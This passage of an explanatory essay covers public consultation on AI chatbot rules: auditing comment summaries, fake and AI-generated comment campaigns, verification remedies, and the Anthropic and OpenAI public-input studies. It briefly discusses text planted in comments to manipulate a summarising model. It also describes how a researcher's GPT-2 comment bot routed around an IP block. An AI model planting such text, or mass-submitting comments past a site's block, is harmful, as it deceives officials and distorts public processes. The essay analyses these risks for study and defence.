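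Larger models may resist planted text better, and in these groups it was one contribution among only a handful. It would be a tiny share of 10,000 comments, but even a rare instruction can work. Gudiño-Rosero suggests writing statements for small groups first and then combining them, so that planted text affects less of the material. Coding comments one at a time should have a similar benefit, since planted text could then mislabel mainly its own comment. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers will learn to evade any published detector, so people still need to read some of the comments.

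### An audit of 10,000 comments

Suppose the chatbot company asks its staff to read 300 randomly chosen comments and check whether the summary reflects each one. That number is realistic, since the experts who drew up the 17 themes for the food comments worked from a random sample of 303.

If a given share of the comments contains a certain point, the chance that all 300 miss it is approximately

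(1 − share)^300

For a point in 1% of the comments, this is 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, and for one in 0.1% it is 0.999^300 ≈ 0.74.

| Comments that make the point | Chance that a reading of 300 misses it | Comments to read for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 5% | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 74% | About 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 97% | 9,500 |

Random reading is therefore a good way to check whether the summary left out a point that at least 100 people made. It would easily catch the omission of people who have no doctor. It also gives an estimate of how much the summary leaves out. If 12 of the 300 comments (4%) make a point missing from the summary, then between about 200 and 700 of the 10,000 probably do. But the company would have to read almost everything to be confident of finding the pharmacist's letter this way.

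A search for outliers is more likely to find it. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the researchers first converted the opinions into numbers, as in the Habermas Machine study, so that opinions with similar meanings lie close together. Software then compared how crowded the space around an opinion was with the space around its 20 nearest neighbours:

outlier score = average density around the neighbours ÷ density around the opinion

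A score well above 1 means the opinion is unusual. The researchers flagged the top 10% within each position or topic, which would be about 1,000 comments for the company. At the Department for Transport's rate of one to five hours per 100 responses, staff would need 10 to 50 hours to read them. The pharmacist's letter would probably be flagged, since few other comments on accuracy mention kidneys.

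This search can miss unpopular views because people often express them in ordinary words. The opinions that the software flagged and those whose writers felt outnumbered overlapped by less than 10%. Najera and colleagues suggest another method, which is to run several models and have people read the comments on which the models disagree. Even with the list of themes, the four models split three or four ways, or disagreed about support and opposition, on 21% of the food comments. The same share of the company's comments would be about 2,100.

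To trace omissions, staff also need each comment linked to the summary sentence that reflects it, or marked as missing from the summary. Zaghouani argues that users should treat a machine's output as a hypothesis to check with experts and participants.

Contributors can use the same links to correct a draft, and this works surprisingly well for small groups. Suppose each contributor has a 20% chance of checking the draft and objecting to an omission. If ten people made the same point, the chance that none of them objects is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance that the random reading also misses it is 0.74 × 0.11, or about 8%. (This assumes that they act independently, and that someone reads the objections.)

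However, the pharmacist has an 80% chance of not objecting, and the random reading barely improves those odds. For a point only one person makes, the company has to rely mainly on the outlier search.

### When one comment outweighs a theme

Searching this hard for a single letter makes sense because counting comments can show what people prefer, but not whether a dose is safe. The pharmacist's letter is relevant to that question, while the 1,900 requests for accurate information are not.

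Often, few people are in a position to know something that could change a rule. *DOCKET* (2026) found that in comments on US regulations, industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about whether the agency had the legal authority to act, and unions about safety. An argument that would invalidate a whole rule might therefore appear in only a few comments. This is one reason US agencies must answer significant comments even when few people make them.

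Like experts, a patient who followed a chatbot's advice and got worse knows something that most commenters don't. *DOCKET* found that when language models wrote comments on proposed rules, only 0.8% of their claims drew on experience, and 60% concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the claims in people's comments. Summarising comments is a different task, but a model with the same tendencies might turn a patient's story into a general concern about quality.

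Rare comments can also be wrong, and a company that treated every outlier as a discovery would waste a lot of time. Staff could apply the American test for a significant comment to each unusual claim, then have someone qualified check the claims that pass. A kidney specialist could probably check the pharmacist's claim in a few minutes, while another thousand comments about accuracy wouldn't settle it.

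## Who is speaking, and whether the number of comments should count

Whether the pharmacist's claim about kidney disease is true doesn't depend on who wrote her letter. But the 1,900 requests for accurate information matter mainly because there are so many of them, and that number means little if one person sent them all. In that case, even a perfectly faithful summary would give the product team the false impression that many people had made the request.

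### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public to comment on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster service. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state attorney general's investigators found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

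| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for a broadband industry group | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry group, Broadband for America, includes AT&T and Comcast and spent $4.2 million on the comments. It hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), they were supposed to get people to comment by offering prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they copied names and addresses they already had and said those people had agreed to join the campaign. One company used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

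The student used software to submit comments automatically under fake names. Investigators never found out who sent the other 1.6 million, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

Internal documents show that the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so concluded that they had not broken New York law. But the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and to change how they run such campaigns.

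### Comments that no longer look alike

Many of the fake comments from 2017 were easy to spot because software had made them by swapping synonyms in a fixed sentence. If a sentence has eight parts and each part has three possible wordings, the software can produce 3^8 = 6,561 versions, but they all have the same structure. Language models can write fake comments that don't share a structure, so people can no longer rely on that clue to spot them.

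Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested this in October 2019 on a proposal by Idaho to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. As Weiss describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, he trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals. He read about 2,000 of the comments it generated and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. A program then submitted them to the federal website over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the government received. The website blocked his computer's address after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. As soon as the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew all his comments.

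He then asked 108 people to tell the machine's comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised only 31% of the machine's comments, and nobody identified the one that began "As a physician and health educator". They also mistook a third of the other comments for machine writing, often apparently because of typos, poor grammar or too many capital letters.

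Weiss picked the best comments by hand, which made the model look more capable than it was. But GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards, and current models can write thousands of convincing letters without anyone selecting them.

Politicians also have trouble telling machine-written messages from human ones. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails, half of them written by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators. Legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails as often as to the human-written ones on three of the six issues, and slightly less often on the other three.

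### Recent campaigns

The best-known recent case is that of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 16.8 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board rejected rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. Food Manufacturing's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces* reports that the district estimated the furnace rules would prevent about 2,490 early deaths over 26 years. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that public records later showed more than 20,000 comments against the rules came through the company CiviClick. The company advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

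The emails' language and metadata made the district's staff suspicious, so they contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment (Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*). This suggests that the campaign used some people's names without permission, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. The district never definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments, despite some headlines to the contrary.

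Similar complaints followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where residents told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments on pollution rules that carried their names. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules on gas water heaters.

A woman in New Mexico said that someone had used her name without her knowledge to support a data centre called Project Jupiter. The state's environment department changed its comment portal in August 2026 (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*). In October, the state's attorney general wrote that a "substantial share" of the comments on the project's air quality permit raised concerns (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter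 public comments raise concerns*).

### Whether campaigns change decisions

The South Coast board rejected the rules seven to five. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the result, because most items on the board's agenda attract no more than a handful of comments. But before the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles had also warned that the federal government would challenge such rules in court (Los Angeles Times, *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge*, 2025). Opponents also argued that the rules would make appliances less affordable. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have mattered, but nobody has shown that they did.

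Research on federal agencies suggests that mass comment campaigns, which produce large numbers of identical or similar comments, usually have little effect on final rules. The Brennan Center says it is well documented that regulators tend to discount comments about preferences or values in favour of a few detailed technical ones, often from industry. The political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues had similar findings when they studied campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency. These studies cannot rule out subtler effects, such as persuading an agency to delay a rule or never propose it.

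The net neutrality case is also evidence against a simple link between the number of comments and the outcome. The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two, although the investigators found more fake comments against repeal (9.3 million) than for it (8.5 million). Weiss cites estimates that over 99% of the comments that seemed unique and authentic also opposed repeal. Those estimates came from text analysis and may be wrong, but it is hard to argue that the FCC followed the majority of either the fake comments or the authentic ones.

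A local board may be easier to sway than a federal agency. Most of the South Coast board's members are local elected officials, who have reason to care how many constituents are angry. A federal agency has specialist staff and has to defend its reasoning in court.

### Why rulemaking is not a vote

American lawyers often say that rulemaking is not a vote. An agency has to act on the evidence within limits set by a legislature, and its duty to answer significant comments depends on their content. An agency that followed the majority of commenters would also hand its decisions to whoever could organise or pay for the most letters.

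Supporters of counting comments point out that evidence alone cannot settle many rules. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a pollutant will kill, but not how much a family should pay for a new heater to prevent those deaths. According to the Brennan Center, ignoring comments about values arguably undercuts the democratic legitimacy of decisions and favours groups that can afford technical studies. On this view, the number of comments can be useful evidence that a concern reaches beyond a few activists and that people feel strongly enough to write. Ordinary polls are better at measuring how widely people hold a view than how much they would do about it.

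Letters show strong feeling only if writing them takes effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor of West Sacramento, told Planning Magazine that public participation relies on "some friction, some effort". He asked how he can know what really matters to the public if AI reduces this effort to zero. Identical postcards and online petitions were already weaker evidence of strong feeling, though a person still had to sign them.

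Questions about an AI system's values are often more like the question of the heater's price than the toxicologist's estimate, so the public's preferences should carry more weight than they do in a dispute over a safe dose. But the chatbot company should measure those preferences with a method that a campaign cannot sway with money. A sudden increase in comments is still a good reason to find out what people are worried about.

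### Remedies and what they cost

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, made nonbinding recommendations about these problems in 2021. It distinguished mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments falsely attributed to someone. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, covers the same three. The distinction matters because 6,000 people can sign the same letter without doing anything wrong, but even one comment under a stolen name is a fraud. The Conference advised agencies to use software that finds duplicates, to consider publishing only one example from each set of identical comments, and to let people request the removal of comments falsely sent in their names.

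Removing duplicate comments saves readers time and has little downside. But if an agency keeps one copy without recording how many it received, it loses the evidence that thousands of people signed. Deduplication software also works less well when a language model words every letter differently.

Identity checks range from a box that says "I am not a robot" to a code sent by phone or email. The Brennan Center notes that even the newer bot-screening puzzles can obstruct people with visual impairments, and they collect data about users. Weiss notes that requiring a phone number or email address would end fully anonymous comments, although an agency could accept those separately and label them. A well-funded campaign could still get thousands of numbers, but it would leave evidence for investigators. He advises against blocking IP addresses because that could shut out soldiers overseas or volunteers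 writing from the same office.

**Proof of personhood** would let people show that they are human without saying who they are. A trusted organisation would check each person once and issue a single digital credential. A website could then use cryptography to confirm that the credential was valid and had not already been used to comment, without learning its owner's name. This would have stopped the student, working alone, from sending 7.7 million comments. But it would shut out people who lack the necessary documents or devices, and it would give power to whoever issues the credentials. A campaign could also pay people to lend theirs.

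Disclosure could cover the use of AI, the campaign's sponsor, or both. People who intend to deceive will not admit to using AI, and detection software can wrongly flag human writing. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough. Disclosing the sponsor seems more useful, since the broadband industry's hidden role would have mattered just as much if people had written every letter. However, some small groups may fear retaliation if they have to name their donors.

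**Random sampling** is a good replacement for counting comments because the surveyor chooses whom to ask, so a campaign cannot add people. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users would estimate their preferences to within about three percentage points if everyone answered, though in practice many would not. Sampling is a poor replacement for reading the comments, because a survey with fixed questions would almost certainly miss the pharmacist.

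### California's new law

California has taken a different approach by defining who counts as a participant. Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, passed its final votes 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate (LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026)), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The usual summaries give no start date, but most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the bill's text.

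The law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in seven state laws on public records, open meetings, regulations, environmental review and coastal planning. Agencies may use certain tools to check for AI. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

Its practical effect is uncertain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written before the final votes, pointed out that no agency treated AI systems as people anyway. The ban on impersonation therefore seems more important, although its section sets no penalty. The ban also applies only to impersonation done with AI, so other laws would have to cover a lead generator that pasted stolen names under a template.

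Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an official could declare someone to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not accurately determine who wrote a comment without invading privacy, and that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias.

Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, accepts that verification is difficult but thinks the law's principle still matters. In his view, if an interest group can automate participation at no cost, participation has "effectively been abolished". This is a strong reason to forbid invented participants, but it does not apply to someone who uses AI to write one letter.

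### People who need help to write

A campaign can fabricate a supporter without AI, as the lead generators did, and a real person can use AI to express a sincere belief. Suppose a user with dyslexia tells a language model that she has no doctor and wants plain answers. It writes three clear paragraphs, and she has them read aloud, removes a sentence she disagrees with and sends the rest. She is much like a client who approves a lawyer's letter.

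If the company rejects AI-written comments, it rejects her letter. If she writes without help, Weiss's experiment suggests that readers may take her spelling mistakes for signs of a bot. A strict filter could exclude her either way, while a campaign using a good model and stolen names might get through.

SB 1159 is meant to protect people like her. After the committee's analysis, lawmakers added a clause that lets people use AI for their own contact with government, including as assistive technology, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". That limit is sensible for one woman sending one letter, but it is less clear what counts as ordinary for a tenant activist who writes to 40 councils.

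AI help can make public comments less useful to the officials who read them. In *Publicly Available AI Tools Will Change Public Participation*, Fung (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write letters about a plan for Liverpool as if from a resident. The drafts made some fair points but did not connect them to local context or personal experience. Fung warns that such drafts can exaggerate a user's complaint and add arguments the user never held. An official could then spend hours answering objections that nobody has.

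An Irish body that hears appeals about access to environmental information now accepts them only by post or through a web form. It stopped accepting them by email partly because of long AI-written submissions containing mistakes and irrelevant references. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes an official who said staff could miss something in such long texts. But another official worried about accessibility, and a third wanted exceptions for people who were not "tech savvy".

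The chatbot company could ask each person to say in one sentence, typed or spoken in any language, what they most want changed, and let them attach a longer letter. This would show readers which point the person cares about, even if they didn't write the letter themselves, but it would not prove that the person exists.

### One campaign with 6,000 comments

Suppose an association of clinics wants the company's chatbot to say only "see a doctor". It recruits supporters in waiting rooms and uses a language model to write a different letter for each of them. The campaign supplies 6,000 of the 10,000 comments. The other 4,000 divide in the same proportions as the company's original comments.

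The company could simply count comments. It could also list the distinct arguments, counting each once however many people made it. Or it could weight the comments so that groups of commenters match their share of the chatbot's users, as pollsters do. Say a quarter of users have no doctor, but only 800 of the 10,000 commenters are in that position. Of those 800, 50 want the chatbot to say only "see a doctor". Of the 9,200 commenters who have a doctor, 6,950 want this, including everyone in the campaign. The weighted share is

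75% × 6,950/9,200 + 25% × 50/800 ≈ 58%

| Position | Comments | Distinct arguments | Weighted to users | Weighted, without the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say only "see a doctor" | 7,000 (70%) | 8 | 58% | 24% |
| Plain answer, then advice to see a doctor | 2,200 (22%) | 9 | 25% | 54% |
| Plain answer without that advice | 560 (6%) | 7 | 14% | 16% |
| Something else | 240 (2%) | Not counted | 3% | 6% |

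The cautious rule appears to win by a wide margin in a raw count of comments. Weighting the comments by access to a doctor more than doubles the share for a plain answer without the advice, because people who have no doctor are no longer underrepresented. The cautious rule still wins, because a campaign recruited most of the commenters who have a doctor, and this weighting can't correct for that. Without the campaign, a plain answer followed by advice wins easily.

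The 6,000 letters hardly change the list of arguments. They contain only four, and other commenters made three of those. The fourth is that clinics cannot tell what the chatbot has already told their patients. The company should consider that point even if the whole campaign turns out to be fake. But it should not treat the totals of 8, 9 and 7 as a score, because a language model could easily supply another 50 arguments for either side.

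Whether to leave the campaign out depends on whether its supporters are real. If the association invented them, the company should ignore the 6,000 signatures. If patients read and approved their letters, deleting the letters would be unfair, because those patients are no less sincere than anyone else. Checking afterwards may not work, because at the South Coast's response rate, writing to 300 of the supposed senders would get roughly nine replies. Asking people to confirm their comments when they send them would be better.

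Even sincere comments from 6,000 patients would not show what most users want, and neither would comments from the remaining 4,000 volunteers. To learn that, the company should survey a random sample of users. It can then leave the comment form open to everyone, without identity checks, and judge each argument on its merits. It would need to contact people mainly when their comments rely on their own experience, such as a patient's report that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose.

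## Whether public input changes the model, and who answers for it

The chatbot company could survey a random sample of its users, judge every argument on its merits, report the results faithfully, and still adopt the rule it had already planned. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published enough about a consultation for outsiders to trace part of the process of incorporating the public's answers into a model, and to see where staff changed or dropped those answers.

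### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic asked American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a group that tests ways for society to shape AI. CIP liked Anthropic's training method because written principles steer a model directly. A sentence from a member of the public could, in principle, become one of the principles used to train the model.

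*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,002 participants used Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the results into a "Public" constitution and trained a model on it. They trained a second model on the "Standard" constitution, the principles Anthropic was then using for Claude. The training was otherwise identical, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

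The researchers, some from Anthropic and some from CIP, made choices at every stage.

| Stage | What the researchers decided | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Match US adults on age, gender, income and region | Nobody outside the US took part, and the survey firm could not match on race |
| Screening | Exclude people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI | Fewer confused answers, but no input from people new to AI |
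| Examples | Write 21 opening statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's document | Participants saw what kind of statement to write |
| Moderation | Remove duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements | 275 statements remained |
| Selection | Rank by group-aware consensus and stop at 95 ideas | The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723 out of 1 |
| Merging | Combine similar statements by hand | Each idea appears once |
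| Rewording | Turn statements into instructions to the model | "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful" |
| Training | Use the same set of harmful prompts for both models | The prompts did not target the public's particular concerns |

Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But AI systems also affect the other 42%.

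During moderation, the researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a chatbot the means to report a crime. That was a sensible technical judgement in 2023, but it also removed a contested moral question from the vote. The question becomes a practical one once a model can send emails by itself.

The researchers counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's own document and took the same number from the public, partly because they feared that a document of a different length would disrupt the training. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half fell below the cut-off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no correct cut-off exists.

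Merging the statements also removed repetition from the public's document, and repetition can give an idea extra weight in training. Anthropic's document still repeats itself (the word "harmless" appears six times). The researchers merged the public's statements to avoid favouring an idea merely because several people had submitted it independently.

None of this looks like an attempt to steer the outcome. Several researchers did the merging independently and settled their differences by consensus, and the team published its data and code. But Huang and colleagues don't describe any step where participants approved the finished constitution.

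### How the public's model behaved

The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public's constitution gave more weight to objectivity and to access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The Public and Standard models performed almost identically on tests of broad knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Another test measured whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

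People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful but rated the Standard model slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rank one another. It implies that raters would prefer the Standard model on this measure about 53% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

The constitutions seem to explain some differences in the models' behaviour. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to answer. On political surveys, the Public model's answers resembled those of Americans slightly less than the Standard model's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model more often declined to give opinions. If so, its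 answers were less like the public's because it followed the public's wish for impartiality.

These results show that a usable model can be trained on ordinary people's principles. They are weaker evidence that the model did what participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so a participant who voted for both honesty and kindness had no say over what it should do when the two conflicted.

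### What reached Claude

The Public model was for research, but *Democratic AI is Possible*, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public's document to train a model it released. It was probably the clause about disability. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, notes that Anthropic added respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. The public's input did affect a commercial product, though the effect was small for an exercise that produced 95 ideas.

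Anthropic wrote its much longer constitution of January 2026 differently. In it, Askell and colleagues list five authors, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thank external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri complains that the 79-page constitution never mentions the 2023 experiment and uses none of its lessons. Abiri writes that Anthropic's researchers had shown that democratic input works, and "the company's product arm ignored the evidence".

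It's easy to confirm that the reference is missing but harder to establish that the company learned nothing, since its staff could have absorbed the public's concern for objectivity without citing it. Outsiders would need an account of what happened to each public principle to know whether staff adopted, rejected or forgot it. Abiri also describes the 50% overlap as 50% divergence. The arithmetic is correct, but a principle that appears in only one document does not necessarily conflict with the other document.

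A public constitution would have governed only some of Anthropic's models. The 2026 document covers the general-access versions of Claude, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, it relied on its contract. People who help write a constitution should know which models it covers.

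Anthropic invites criticism, but the invitation does not oblige it to answer. *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, quotes the company's hope that "an external community can arise to critique documents like this" and responds by asking it to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Lawfare noted that the document's importance would depend partly on which outsiders may help to shape it, which it considered still unclear.

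### What OpenAI did with the public's answers

OpenAI's 2025 study asked people about a model's behaviour rather than its principles. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked answers to them. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking about 80% of the time.

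That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, which seems likely, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The company also concedes that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' choices even where the text of the Spec did not support them. Another model could interpret the same text differently.

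Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) sets out OpenAI's decisions on three proposals:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification on political persuasion. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive content, and the new wording allows content for a broad audience whatever the politician, party or campaign. It still forbids exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
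- It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants favoured, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It deferred erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported. The company had intended to allow this anyway but wanted more research and better safeguards first.

OpenAI adopted a change that clarified an existing rule, but not the two proposals that would have allowed something new. This does not show that the company was insincere, because one persuasive message written for one voter may be harmless while a million of them could distort an election. But OpenAI designed the study to show participants single conversations, which gave them no reason to consider this risk. If it had explained the risk and asked again, it would have learned whether people still wanted tailored content. As conducted, the study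 would have failed the English test of giving people enough information on this issue.

In other respects OpenAI did better than South Africa's Parliament with the procurement bill. It named proposals it turned down, gave reasons and released the data, so outsiders can check its reading of the results. It also listed legitimacy among the study's limitations, because people may find it hard to interpret a process with so many automated parts.

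Public input has remained advisory since then. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes since 2024 because of public feedback, which it receives through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Group approval probably catches more mistakes than approval by one person, but it also makes it hard for participants to find out who rejected a proposal or to hold anyone responsible.

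### Why a developer is not a parliament

South Africa's Parliament may reject what the public tells it, but it answers to voters and the courts. Voters do not elect an AI developer's staff, and the developer chooses the question, the sample and how to respond to the results. If it ignores the results, participants usually cannot challenge that decision in court.

The company is unelected, which weakens its claim to ignore the public's answers. But the 1,002 Americans who gave those answers are unelected too, so they have no right to command the company. More plausibly, it has a duty to consider what they said and to explain its decision to them if it does something else.

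One argument for such a duty is based on the decision's effects. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when people cannot easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. The medical rule seems to qualify, because bad advice about a dose can harm a child whose parent asked the question, and the child did not choose the chatbot. The chatbot's default tone probably doesn't qualify, since a user can ask it to be more formal.

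A second argument is that a company that uses the public's participation to justify its values can hardly disclaim responsibility for considering the public's answers. OpenAI, for example, calls greater legitimacy a key goal of its study. English law has a similar rule for public bodies. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a body that chooses to consult must do so properly, even if no law required it to consult. People give their time to a consultation because they believe someone will consider their answers. That reason for the rule also applies when a chatbot company consults the public, although the rule itself does not bind the company.

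Opponents reply that a chatbot is a private product. A newspaper editor doesn't have to explain to readers why she rejected their suggestions, and a company's directors answer to its shareholders. Under a legal duty, a judge reviewing how a developer weighed opinions on political content could also end up influencing what the model says about politicians. Ovadya and colleagues respond that serving shareholders benefits society only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually takes government action. They don't resolve the danger of state control over a model's speech, and that danger is a good reason for courts not to rule on the merits of a developer's decisions.

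Others argue that dissatisfied users can choose another model. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most decisions about their own use of AI. But switching is difficult when a model comes built into a phone or an employer's software, and it doesn't help the child in the example above.

The remaining objection is that users do not belong to a single electorate. A thousand Americans have no special standing to write rules for a user in Kenya, and OpenAI's wider sample still leaned heavily towards the United States. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that even within one country, a collective constitution imposes the majority's principles on users who disagreed with them. These are strong reasons not to let a sample's views bind everyone, but much weaker reasons to reject a duty to consider public input, because the pharmacist's warning about kidney disease deserves an answer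 wherever she lives.

Some critics would leave these decisions to governments rather than have companies consult the public. Ovadya and colleagues think regulation is essential but too slow to cover every choice a developer makes. AI also crosses borders, and some governments are less democratic than the processes a company could run. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to publish how they consulted the public and what they did with the results, while still letting developers choose the values.

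### Ways to share the power

Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a scale of "democracy levels", modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Each step moves one more task from a company, or any other body that decides alone, to a democratic process. For the medical rule, the levels would look like this.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | The medical rule |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rule |
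| L1 | Informs the decision | Participants make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it wishes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | Participants write the rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under criteria set in advance |
| L3 | Binds the company | The company cannot veto the rule unless an agreed procedure finds it infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model |
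| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how to run these processes |

They place Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta's forums at L1. Some of the authors worked at Meta, so this low rating did not favor their employer. OpenAI's study seems to belong at L1 too, because staff interpreted the results and decided what to adopt. Anthropic's experiment could have reached L2 if the company had set its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting the public's statements in advance. Staff would have done much the same work, but participants could have checked it against a published standard.

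A higher level is not always better, because binding a company to a poor process would make a bad decision harder to correct. Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can keep its promise, and whether the public knows about the process. For example, Meta's Oversight Board makes rulings on individual posts that bind the company, which puts those rulings at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

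The exception for infeasible decisions could also become a loophole. OpenAI postponed allowing erotica because it lacked adequate safeguards, and it might have given the same reason under an L3 commitment. The company should not be the only judge of what is feasible, because that would let it keep part of its veto.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, would take the decision away from developers. Each country would write a constitution for AI, and every frontier model operating there would have to train on it or have strong incentives to do so. The process has four stages:

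1. A public campaign explains what AI constitutions are and why they matter.
2. Anyone can contribute ideas through hearings and online consultations.
3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text, largely out of public view so that its members can compromise.
4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps by referendum or through an elected body.

A public constitution would give an AI's principles an origin in a public act, which no company survey can do. Abiri presents it as a thought experiment that assumes AI will transform power in society and that training on a constitution works as developers say. Even if both assumptions hold, a public constitution would not explain why a model gave a particular answer. Courts would also struggle to provide a remedy because, as Abiri points out, developers cannot retrain deployed models after every ruling.

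Public authorship also has risks. A government that dislikes criticism could hold a ratification vote and then require every model to reflect the government's opinions. A developer operating in 50 countries might face 50 constitutions, some of which contradict one another. The proposal therefore suits countries where courts and elections already restrain the government, and it would need firm protection for minorities.

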